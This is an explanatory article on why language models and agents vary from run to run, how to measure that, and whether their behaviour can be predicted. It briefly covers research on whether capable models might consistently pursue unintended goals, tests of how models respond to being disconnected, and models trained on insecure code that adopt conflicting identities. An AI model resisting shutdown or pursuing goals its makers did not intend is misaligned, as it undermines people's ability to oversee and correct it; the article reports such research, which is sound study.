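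Hydari and Iqbal recommend seeded or deterministic runs for this kind of investigation, but point out that a seed alone isn't enough for an agent. A seed doesn't stop a web page or database from changing. To replay the refund agent's decision, the operator would also have to restore the agent's memory, instructions and list of tools, and supply the order record as it stood that day instead of querying the live database.

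Exact repetition also makes ordinary debugging easier. When engineers rewrite part of the serving software and a response changes, they normally have to work out whether the rewrite or a different batch caused the change. With batch invariance, they can rule out the batch.

A less obvious use of reproducibility is in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Usually one piece of software generates the answers and another does the training. Because the two round numbers differently, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, so the model in effect learns from answers generated by a slightly different model.

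Thinking Machines trained a Qwen model on maths problems in three ways to see whether this mismatch matters. With no correction for it, the model's scores collapsed partway through training. With a standard statistical correction, training went smoothly, although the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities (a measure of how much they differ) stayed at about 0.001, with occasional spikes. In the third run, the company made the two pieces of software agree to the last bit, so the divergence was exactly zero, and training went smoothly without a correction.

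LMSYS went further and made the whole training process repeatable, so that two runs on Qwen3-8B produced identical training curves. A researcher who repeats such a run with one setting changed can attribute any difference to that setting.

### Replay is not foresight

A perfectly repeatable model can still surprise its makers on any prompt that nobody has tried. Batch invariance guarantees that "Tell me about Richard Feynman" will get the same response tomorrow as today, but it doesn't help engineers predict the response to "Tell me about Richard Feynman's childhood", which is a new input with its own sequence of probabilities.

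Small changes of wording can lower a model's accuracy even under greedy decoding. *Stochastic CHAOS* reports tests of 17 models on questions from GLUE, a well-known collection of language-understanding tests, and on reworded versions with the same correct answers. Some rewordings were ordinary paraphrases and others were deliberately confusing. With greedy decoding, GPT-4o's accuracy on the reworded questions was 75 to 84 per cent of its accuracy on the originals, depending on the test.

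Replay also doesn't show how often a behaviour occurs. If one seeded response contains a threat, replaying it 1,000 times with the same seed gives 1,000 copies of the threat, whether the model threatens people in half of its responses or in one in a million. Engineers have to vary the seed to learn the rate, and vary the prompt as well to learn how the rate depends on it.

### Does a single deterministic answer hide behaviour?

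*Stochastic CHAOS*, published in January 2026 as a reply to Thinking Machines, argues that deterministic inference is harmful. According to the paper, a tester who looks at only one greedy response per prompt will miss abilities and dangers that the model's other possible responses would reveal.

The basic argument is sound for rare dangers. Suppose that 1 per cent of a model's sampled responses to a prompt recommend a harmful dose of a drug. A tester who samples 100 responses will see the harmful dose once on average, but has about a 37 per cent chance of missing it entirely. Greedy decoding always produces the same response to the prompt, so if that response is safe, the tester will never see the harmful dose, however many times they send the prompt.

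Greedy decoding can also exaggerate a danger. Even a confident model seldom samples its top token at every step of a long text, so sampling may rarely produce the greedy response. If that response contained the harmful dose, a greedy test would show the dose every time, while customers who received sampled responses might hardly ever see it.

The paper's experiments concern accuracy more than rare dangers. In the GLUE experiment, each model answered every question once by greedy decoding and ten times by sampling at a temperature of 0.7. The most common of the ten answers counted as the sampled result. The researchers divided the average accuracy on the reworded questions by the accuracy on the originals, so a ratio of 1 would mean that rewording did not lower accuracy. The table gives the range of ratios over four tests for five of the models.

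| Model | One greedy answer | Most common of ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.75–0.84 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Claude | 0.79–0.82 | 0.85–0.91 |
| DeepSeek | 0.76–0.81 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.79–0.84 | 0.86–0.90 |
| Phi-2 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.86–0.98 |

Sampling did not always give the higher ratio, as Vicuna-7B's ratio on a sentiment test was 0.03 to 0.04 higher with greedy decoding. The paper's numbers are also not entirely consistent, since it gives a range of 0.89 to 0.96 for Llama 3 8B's sampled ratios but lists 0.80 for one of the four tests.

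Other experiments asked models to label the sentiment or sarcasm of reviews and Reddit comments after seeing a few examples, and to write text that met requirements for style and length. *Stochastic CHAOS* reports that taking several samples and selecting among them improved results by as much as 10 to 30 percentage points over greedy decoding.

These comparisons set one greedy answer against several sampled ones, so they can't separate the benefit of randomness from the benefit of voting. Suppose a model gets a yes-or-no question right in 60 per cent of its samples. By the paper's formula, which counts a tie as correct, a vote of ten would be right about 83 per cent of the time. Comparing one greedy answer with one sampled answer would isolate the effect of randomness. The results do support the more modest conclusion that a single greedy answer underestimates what a model can do when a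 developer is willing to sample ten answers.

Voting is also a poor way to find rare behaviour. If the harmful dose appears in 1 per cent of samples, the chance that it makes up at least half of ten samples is about one in 40 million. A tester looking for dangers has to examine each sample.

Where the objection holds, it applies to greedy decoding, which batch-invariant kernels do not require. They keep the arithmetic the same from run to run, and the server can still sample. LMSYS explains that SGLang does this by using the seed to compute a pseudo-random number g_i for each possible token, then picking the token with the highest value of z_i / T + g_i. The numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, so each token is picked with exactly the probability that softmax assigns to it. A tester could send the drug prompt with seeds 1 to 1,000, find perhaps ten harmful responses, and reproduce any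 of them later.

*Stochastic CHAOS* accepts deterministic modes for debugging, regression testing and reinforcement learning, but objects to making them the norm for deployment and evaluation. It argues instead for "distributional reproducibility", where the probabilities of different responses stay stable even though individual responses vary. Stable probabilities are more useful than identical responses to someone who wants to know how often a model recommends a harmful dose.

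The right test therefore depends on how the model will run in deployment. If an operator uses greedy decoding on a batch-invariant server, one greedy run shows exactly what every customer who sends that prompt will receive, until the hardware or software changes. The 1 per cent behaviour will then never occur on that prompt, though it may be the greedy response to a slightly different one. But Amazon's customers can run Claude Fable 5.1 only at a temperature of 1, so greedy decoding would test a configuration that none of them can use.

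## How much does behaviour vary from run to run?

Suppose two models each take a test of 100 questions and each get 70 right. Model A gets the same 70 right every time. Model B has a 70 per cent chance of getting each question right, so it fails different questions each time. A tester who asks each question once can't tell the two models apart, but asking each question ten times makes the difference obvious.

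### What a single run leaves out

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) splits a model's score on question i into two parts, s_i = x_i + ε_i. Here x_i is the average score the model would get on that question over endless repeats, and ε_i is the chance deviation in one particular run. If the n questions are a random selection from a large pool, the variance of the average score is

Var(average score) = (Var(x) + E[σ_i²]) / n

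Var(x) is the variance between questions, which reflects how much they differ in difficulty for the model. σ_i² is the variance within question i, which reflects how much the score on that question changes from run to run, and E[σ_i²] is its average over all questions. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error. A range of about two standard errors on either side of the measured score contains the true score about 95 per cent of the time.

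When each question has one run and a right-or-wrong result, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For both models above it is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 70 per cent give or take 9 points. Averaging ten runs per question cuts model B's standard error to 1.4 points, because all of its variance is between runs of the same question. Model A's standard error stays at 4.6 points because all of its variance is between questions, so only a larger set of questions would make its score more precise.

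Real models fall between these extremes. Miller gives an example where the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the variance within them is 1/6, so two-thirds of the total variance comes from run-to-run variation. Averaging two runs per question cuts the total variance by a third, four runs by a half, and six runs by five-ninths. With 100 questions, the standard error falls from 5 percentage points with one run to 3.5 with four, and more runs cannot bring it below 2.9.

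Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute for repeated runs. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions with one-token answers, a temperature of zero turns a 60 per cent chance of success into certain success and a 40 per cent chance into certain failure. This removes the variance within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4, which extra runs can't reduce. It can also change the average. If the chances of success are spread evenly from one-third to 1, the true average is 67 per cent, but a temperature of zero gives 75 per cent.

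Repeated runs help most when testers compare two models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. If each model is run once and testers compare only the totals, the scores must differ by about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem (pairing) and averaging over many runs lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Both steps are necessary because pairing removes much of the variance in problem difficulty, which the two models share, and averaging removes the run-to-run variance. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that run-to-run variance was typically larger than the variance between problems that remained after pairing.

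### Success once and success every time

An average success rate is also a poor measure of how consistently an agent completes the same task. Programmers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits tasks such as writing code, where they can run tests to find an attempt that worked. *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for work where every attempt affects a real customer.

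If an agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time, independently on each run, it has about a 43 per cent chance (0.9^8) of succeeding in all of eight runs and a 99.999999 per cent chance of succeeding in at least one. It can therefore look quite unreliable or almost perfect, depending on which measure its developer publishes.

Testers can estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs on a task, the estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. For example, if four of five runs succeed, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. The tester then averages the estimates across the tasks.

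The 43 per cent figure assumes that every task has the same 90 per cent chance of success. An agent that always completes nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth has the same average, but its pass^8 is 90 per cent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) states that if the chance of success p varies from task to task, or with any other condition that the k runs share, then pass^k is the average of p^k, which is never lower than the kth power of the average of p. The 43 per cent figure is therefore the lowest possible pass^8 for an agent that averages 90 per cent.

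The gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time can be large. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a result in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded on 61 per cent of the retail tasks in *τ-bench* when given one try, but on only 25 per cent in all eight tries. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2 per cent.

### How consistent are agents?

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) made the largest of the recent measurements in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems whose repairs are checked by automatic tests. They used two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times on all 500 problems, for 60,000 runs in total. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2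 to 6.0 percentage points.

Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation between runs. With one scaffold, the standard deviation for the model Qwen3-32B was 0.7 points at its normal temperature and 1.2 points at zero. Rounding differences on the servers are one likely source of the remaining variation. At the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, the researchers calculate that detecting a real improvement of 2 points takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36. A 2-point gain that developers announce after a single run may therefore be due entirely to chance.

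*ORAgentBench* (2026) tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on planning and optimisation problems, running it three times on each problem inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The table compares these results with two of the combinations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested. The last column shows how often all k runs would have succeeded if every task had been equally hard.

| Agent and tasks | k | Average success | At least once in k | In all k | In all k, if tasks were equally hard |
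|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, software repair | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2, software repair | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, easy planning | 3 | 39.6% | 56.3% | 21.9% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, medium planning | 3 | 28.5% | 43.9% | 14.6% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, hard planning | 3 | 13.7% | 32.4% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

All of these agents resemble a mixture of models A and B. They succeed on every run of a task far more often than they would if failures were random, so they can solve some tasks reliably. But they solve many other tasks on one run and fail them on the next. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 11 of the 34 hard planning problems at least once, but only one of them three times.

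In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined whether models had become more consistent over time. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. The newest models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, and 0.36 if four succeed and one fails. Average consistency was modest for every model, and the newest models were not reliably more consistent on both sets of tasks.

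Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a problem and so vary more between runs. Another possible reason is that the paper's consistency measure gives a perfect score to an agent that fails a task on every run, and smaller models presumably have more such tasks.

A model's total score can be steady from run to run even when its results on individual tasks vary. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, the standard deviation of the total over three complete runs was only 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. Some of that probably came from the grading, since the totals had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points when the language model acting as judge graded the same transcripts three times. On a test of 500 questions, model B would fail each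 question in three runs out of ten, but its total would have a standard deviation of only 2 points.

### Where agents pick up extra variation

A chatbot's answer to a single question can vary because of sampling and the server's arithmetic. An agent has more sources of variation because it works in a loop, which Hydari and Iqbal describe. In each round, the software gives the model a context that includes stored memory, the available tools and information about the outside world. The model generates text, which the software interprets as an action, such as a database query. The tool's result becomes part of the context for the next round.

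Anything that alters one of these steps can alter the rest of the run. In the refund dispute, the agent's memory may contain a new note from an earlier conversation, or the order record may have changed from "in transit" to "delivered". If the database responds slowly, the query may time out, and the software may then retry it or pass the case to a human. The agent's own actions also change the conditions for later runs. Once it has paid a refund, a second run begins with an order that no longer needs one.

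Agents' behaviour varies from run to run even when their tools behave consistently. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) had six models attempt each of 19 office tasks ten times at a temperature of 1, using simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same request. Yagubyan scored the similarity of every pair of runs from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.87 for the sequence of tools used and 0.69 for the details passed to them, such as dates and search terms. Fewer than 5 per cent of the final messages matched exactly.

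Differences in the details did little harm, since many were different ways of writing the same request. Differences in the sequence of tools mattered more. Where a model's runs mostly used the same sequence, 90 per cent of them were correct, compared with 61 per cent where the sequences varied more. Vague instructions, such as a request for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, lowered the similarity of the details to 0.52, compared with 0.72 for clearly specified tasks.

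Yagubyan also found that 60 per cent of the differences between runs began in the first two steps, and recommended that operators watch those steps most closely. But even the hard tasks in the study took only about three tool calls on average, so there were few later steps where a difference could begin.

Bjarnason and colleagues saw the same early divergence in much longer runs. For DeepSWE-preview, two runs typically differed by the fifth token at its normal temperature and by the 56th at temperature zero, both within the first 1 per cent of the text. In one of their examples, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began a repair to Django, a widely used web framework, with the same 93 tokens. The first run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class", looked only inside a file at an assumed location, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second continued "Let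 me check the Django source code", searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

Longer tasks give such differences more chances to arise. *ARIA* (2026), a system that uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to test car dashboard software, repeated six scenarios five times each. Scenarios with one to three steps gave the same outcome every time, while those with more than seven were less stable. Most of the instability came from runs that stopped before reaching a verdict, and the completed runs did not contradict each other. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, likewise found the most variation in tasks that span several applications. A Claude Opus model and a Qwen model each scored 0.80 in their best single run, but the Qwen model could not reproduce its score reliably.

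### Consistent errors and scattered errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked what run-to-run variation implies about the dangers of more capable AI. A model that consistently pursues a goal its makers did not intend is a different danger from one whose failures follow no pattern, which the study compares to industrial accidents. To find out which kind of failure dominates, the researchers used a standard statistical decomposition:

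error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. *Error incoherence* is the variance summed over all questions, divided by the total error. It is 0 if all the error comes from bias and 1 if it all comes from variance.

Models A and B are both wrong 30 per cent of the time, but they have very different error incoherence. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. On each of the 30 questions that model A always fails, its average score is 0, so the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 0. Its error incoherence is 0. Model B averages 0.7 on every question. Its squared bias is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the two add up to its error rate of 0.3. Its error incoherence is 0.21/0.3, or 0.7.

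Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repair, and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers usually took at least 30 samples per question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt between samples, so part of the variance they measured came from differences in the input.

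Error incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, or with the number of actions in software repair, for every model and task the researchers measured. When they split each question's samples at the median length, the longer half also had more incoherent errors, although the two halves were about equally accurate. However, giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered error incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

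The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew larger, their errors became more coherent on easy general-knowledge questions, but stayed the same or became less coherent on the hardest ones. The researchers describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step. In the larger of these models, bias fell faster than variance, so the remaining errors were less coherent. In a survey, people judged more intelligent entities, including animals, companies and AI models, to be less coherent, but this measures only people's impressions.

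Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with o4-mini, whose variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32. Averaging ten of model B's answers would cut its variance from 0.21 to 0.021 and its error incoherence from 0.7 to about 0.19. An agent often can't average over several attempts, because it can't undo a refund or a file deletion and try again.

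### What the critics said

Critics objected that error incoherence has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything scores 0, or perfectly coherent, while a model that almost never errs can score close to 1 if its few errors are scattered. The critics also doubted that researchers can learn anything from these measurements about far more capable systems, which developers are training to pursue long, complicated tasks.

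Hägele and colleagues conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that their online summary had overstated some implications. Their revised summary uses the term "error incoherence" and makes clear that the measure describes the composition of a model's errors, not their number. One of the researchers defended the main argument, replying that developers work hard to reduce total error but do little to change the balance between bias and variance. He also argued that a powerful model whose rare errors are scattered would be safer, because it would not pursue the same wrong goal every time.

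Another objection is that the difficulty of the questions could produce both the long reasoning and the scattered errors, since models reason for longer on harder questions. The researchers anticipated this and split the samples within each question. But a critic pointed out that a short argument may plausibly support only one or two answers to a question, while a long argument can support many more. Longer samples would then scatter more because of the question, regardless of the model. The study therefore shows that longer reasoning and scattered errors are correlated, but not that the reasoning causes the scatter.

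### Later tests

Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. In October 2026, *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues) re-examined the study's data and tested newer models with a different method.

They found a flaw in the main measure for multiple-choice questions, which decomposes the error using logarithms instead of squares. This makes the model's "average answer" almost identical to its most common answer, so if that answer is right, the bias is close to zero and nearly all of the error counts as variance. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine scores 1.000, the maximum, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. Model B would score about 1 instead of 0.7.

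The score can therefore rise simply because larger models get more questions right. The squared form behaves similarly. If a question has only right and wrong outcomes and the model's success rate on it is p, the variance is p(1 − p) and the error is 1 − p, so the error incoherence is p. Raising the success rate on that question from 70 to 90 per cent would raise its error incoherence from 0.7 to 0.9.

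Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the same data, including how often two samples of an answer disagree and how often a model fails a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in each of three families, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. This result seriously weakens the claim that larger models are more erratic on hard questions. It weakens the finding about long reasoning less, because models were less accurate on the questions that took longer, and lower accuracy would tend to lower the score.

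For their own test, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions with clear meanings and either high stakes or an obviously preferable answer. One was whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They put each question 20 times to each of 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Another model sorted the answers into groups that contradicted one another. All 20 answers were compatible on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions, depending on the model tested.

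These results are compatible with the variation seen in agents, because the questions were short and involved no tools. They don't show whether long reasoning still makes newer models' errors vary from run to run, because the researchers turned reasoning off for most of the models that offer it.

The same test found severe inconsistency in models that researchers had deliberately trained on narrow sets of bad examples. When asked 20 times who it was, the ordinary GPT-4.1 took the same position every time. A version trained to write insecure code gave answers that fell into five incompatible identities, and a tester who asked once would have seen only one of them. Twenty repeats are enough to reveal variation this common, but not behaviour that appears less than once in a thousand responses.

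## Does a model have to be run before its behaviour can be known?

Some people hold that certain qualities of a language model can be discovered only by running it, and that even someone with every weight and unlimited time could not work them out in advance. This idea is much older than language models.

### Surprise and calculation

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". One version of this claim is that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that machines surprised him "with great frequency".

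Turing said that machines surprised him because he had either not calculated enough to know what to expect or calculated in a hurry. He might assume that the voltage was the same at two points in a circuit, forget the assumption, and be surprised by the experiment. He thought that people who denied machines could surprise anyone wrongly assumed that a person who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

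Surprise of this kind depends on the observer. Turing could have predicted the voltage on paper if he had been more careful. Similarly, a developer's surprise at a released model doesn't prove that the surprise was unavoidable, since the developer may have skipped a test.

A stronger example from Turing is a small program he wrote for the Manchester computer, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies alone to predict the reply to a number they had not tried. There are about 10^16 such numbers, so a thousand years of questions, one every two seconds, would cover fewer than two in every million. However, anyone with the program's text could have worked through its instructions by hand to find the reply to a new number before running the program on it.

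But working through a program's instructions by hand is just a slow way of running it. The stronger claim is that running some systems is the quickest way to learn what they will do.

### Properties that only simulation reveals

The philosopher Mark Bedau made this claim precise in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He considered a system of many small parts, with a rule for how they change from one moment to the next. A large-scale property of the system is *weakly emergent* if an observer can derive it from the rule and the external conditions (the starting state and anything that later enters from outside), but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step.

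Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It takes place on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A dead cell becomes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. Some patterns are easy to predict, such as a square of four living cells, which never changes. The R pentomino, a pattern of five living cells, is hard to predict. It throws out debris in all directions, and the only known way to find out whether it would grow for ever was to run it. Running it showed that it stops growing after 1,103 steps.

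By Bedau's definition, a weakly emergent property has no shortcut for predicting it, rather than one that people are too slow or too ignorant to find. Even a being with unlimited computing speed would have to simulate the system. The definition applies to deterministic systems, such as the Game of Life, as well as to systems that involve chance. Where a system involves chance, Bedau counts each random event as one of the external conditions. For a language model that samples its tokens, the random draws would be among those conditions.

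He also admitted that he had no proof that simulation is the only way to learn the R pentomino's fate. His evidence was that nobody had found another way. For language models too, the lack of a known shortcut is a good reason to run the model but doesn't prove that no shortcut exists.

Nora Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, argues that the definition is too loose and that a weakly emergent property must also be compressible, meaning that it has a shorter description than a full list of the underlying details. The qualities people notice in released models meet this requirement. For example, "it flatters users" briefly describes a pattern across millions of responses. Such a pattern may be impossible to foresee from the weights, but a tester who has seen it in a few hundred responses can expect it in the next one.

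### A simple rule with no known shortcut

In *A New Kind of Science*, Stephen Wolfram describes a closely related idea called *computational irreducibility*. A system is computationally irreducible if its outcome can effectively be found only by tracing each step. By contrast, a formula can give the state of some systems, such as an idealised planet in orbit, after any number of steps.

His best-known candidate is Rule 30, a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that changes all at once according to a fixed rule. Each cell is 0 or 1. Let p, q and r be the current values of a cell's left neighbour, the cell itself and its right neighbour. The cell's next value is the remainder when p + q + r + qr is divided by 2. Starting from a single 1, with 0 everywhere else, the first five rows are:

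```
        1
      1 1 1
    1 1 0 0 1
  1 1 0 1 1 1 1
1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

Rule 30's centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Anyone who continues it with pencil and paper will get the same digits, yet the column looks random. Wolfram (2019) reports in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that it did not become periodic in the first billion steps. Finding the nth digit by direct simulation takes about n² cell updates, or roughly a trillion for the millionth digit.

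Removing the qr term from the formula makes the problem easy. This leaves p + q + r, which is Rule 150. In the column next to its centre, the nth digit is 0 if n in binary ends in an even number of zeros and 1 if it ends in an odd number. A million in binary has 20 digits and ends in six zeros, so the millionth digit is 0.

Wolfram suspects that Rule 30 has no comparable shortcut, but he has not proved it. In 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether the nth digit can be found in fewer than about n steps. The extra term alone does not prove irreducibility, because Rule 22 is also nonlinear and *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30*, a 2026 paper, gives an exact formula for its pattern. The paper leaves the question open for Rule 30.

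Mathematicians can prove some things about Rule 30 even without a shortcut to individual digits. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that the centre column never settles permanently on 0 or on 1. No simulation could establish this, because it would have to run for ever. When Condrey wrote in September 2026, it was still unknown whether the column eventually repeats some longer pattern.

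Frequencies can also be easier to learn than individual results. In Rule 30's centre column, 1s make up 48.1 per cent of the first 1,000 digits and 50.0025 per cent of the first billion. A short run gives a good estimate of the frequency in a much longer one, though it doesn't help predict the billionth digit. Bedau makes a similar point about the Game of Life. Observers can measure how often random starting patterns quickly produce a "glider", a small shape that travels across the grid, but they usually have to run a particular pattern to find out whether it will produce one.

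Whether a system must be run depends on what someone wants to know about it. The exact text of a model's response to a new prompt is like a distant digit of Rule 30. A general tendency is more like the frequency of a digit, and running the model on some prompts can reveal a good deal about how it will behave on others.

### Rice's theorem

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof in 1953 that no general method can predict what every program will do. Rice's theorem covers any property of a program's results, rather than its code, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has such a property.

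No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "threat". If such a checker existed, it could also be used to determine whether any program M stops. One could build a second program that runs M with its output hidden and prints "threat" only if M finishes, then run the checker on that second program. But Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will stop (the halting problem).

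The same limit applies to the Game of Life. Conway proved that its patterns can be arranged to carry out any computation, so, as Bedau notes, no algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will ever stabilise.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but it doesn't prevent anyone from establishing what one particular program does. For example, reading a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" is enough to know what it does. The theorem also depends on programs that may run for ever or accept inputs of unlimited length.

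A language model with a fixed context limit and a maximum response length falls outside the theorem. It has a finite number of possible prompts, and under greedy decoding each has one response under fixed arithmetic conditions. A tester could in principle list every prompt, run the model on each, and search the responses for threats. With sampling, the tester would calculate the probability of a threat for each prompt instead. (Agents are less clear-cut. If an agent can write unlimited notes to outside storage and read them back, the agent as a whole has no such bound, even though the model inside it does.)

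The list is far too long for this to work in practice. The table is based on a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a tester who can check a billion prompts per second.

| Prompt length in tokens | Number of possible prompts | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 billion | 2.5 seconds |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^14 | 35 hours |
| 4 | 6.25 × 10^18 | about 200 years |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10^23 | about 10 million years |
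| 6 | 1.6 × 10^28 | about 500 billion years |

Checking every possible six-token prompt, the length of "ChatGPT is great!", would take about 36 times the present age of the universe. Most of these sequences are gibberish, but even without gibberish there would be too many longer prompts to check. With only ten sensible choices for each token, there would be 10^100 sensible prompts of 100 tokens.

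A proof that covered all prompts at once would avoid checking them one by one, as Condrey's proof avoids an endless simulation. It would have to rest on some exact regularity in the model's weights, and a property such as "never threatens anyone" is hard even to define exactly.

The obstacle for language models, unlike Rule 30, is therefore that there are too many prompts to test them all. A tester can find the model's response to any one prompt in seconds by running it, so a shortcut for predicting that response would save little time.

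### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

Developers also want to know what a model will be able to do before they pay to train it. They can estimate this by running smaller models and extrapolating.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) reported in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that developers could calculate in advance how a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, would fall as they scaled the model up. The loss followed a smooth curve when they increased the model's size, training data and computation in the right proportions, but specific abilities did not. Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8 per cent right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80 per cent. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic,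 compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a particular day.

Later that year, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In their examples, performance stayed close to random guessing until the models reached a certain size, then rose well above it. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across several sciences, counts 137 such abilities in the 2022 paper's appendix.

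The Word in Context test, in which a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how a sensible forecast could fail. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the cause. But Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without the changes they had proposed.

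### Were the jumps real?

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied that many of these jumps came from how researchers had scored the tests. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits, and successively larger models improve steadily, getting 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of individual digits right. If errors in different digits are independent, the models get the whole answer right 0.2, 3, 17 and 59 per cent of the time. A researcher who gives credit only for complete answers will therefore see scores stay near zero and then rise sharply.

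*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a pass mark can have an even stronger effect. If the pass mark is 50 and four models score 25, 35, 45 and 55, only the fourth passes, although the scores rise by 10 points each time.

When the Stanford group rescored addition problems to give credit for partly correct answers, the improvement became gradual. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, nobody had claimed that image models had emergent abilities, but when Schaeffer applied similarly harsh scoring to one, its performance appeared to jump suddenly.

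Wei and colleagues had already conceded part of this, noting that on six of their tasks, small models were getting better at predicting the correct answers while their test scores remained near chance. But they pointed out that jumps also appeared in multiple-choice tests, which have no long answer to get partly right, and that no one could use the gradual improvement to predict when the score would rise. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the Stanford paper had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

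Later work supports a position between the two. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their loss instead of their size. On two large multiple-choice tests, performance began to improve only when the loss fell below a certain level. The same threshold appeared when the researchers measured the probability the model gave the correct answer instead of marking each answer right or wrong, so right-or-wrong scoring could not fully explain it.

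More recent studies have looked for sudden changes as a single model trains. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) started from the Stanford criticism, used continuous measures, and still found abrupt changes. A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps. Researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous scores and in models' internal representations. They do not yet know which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

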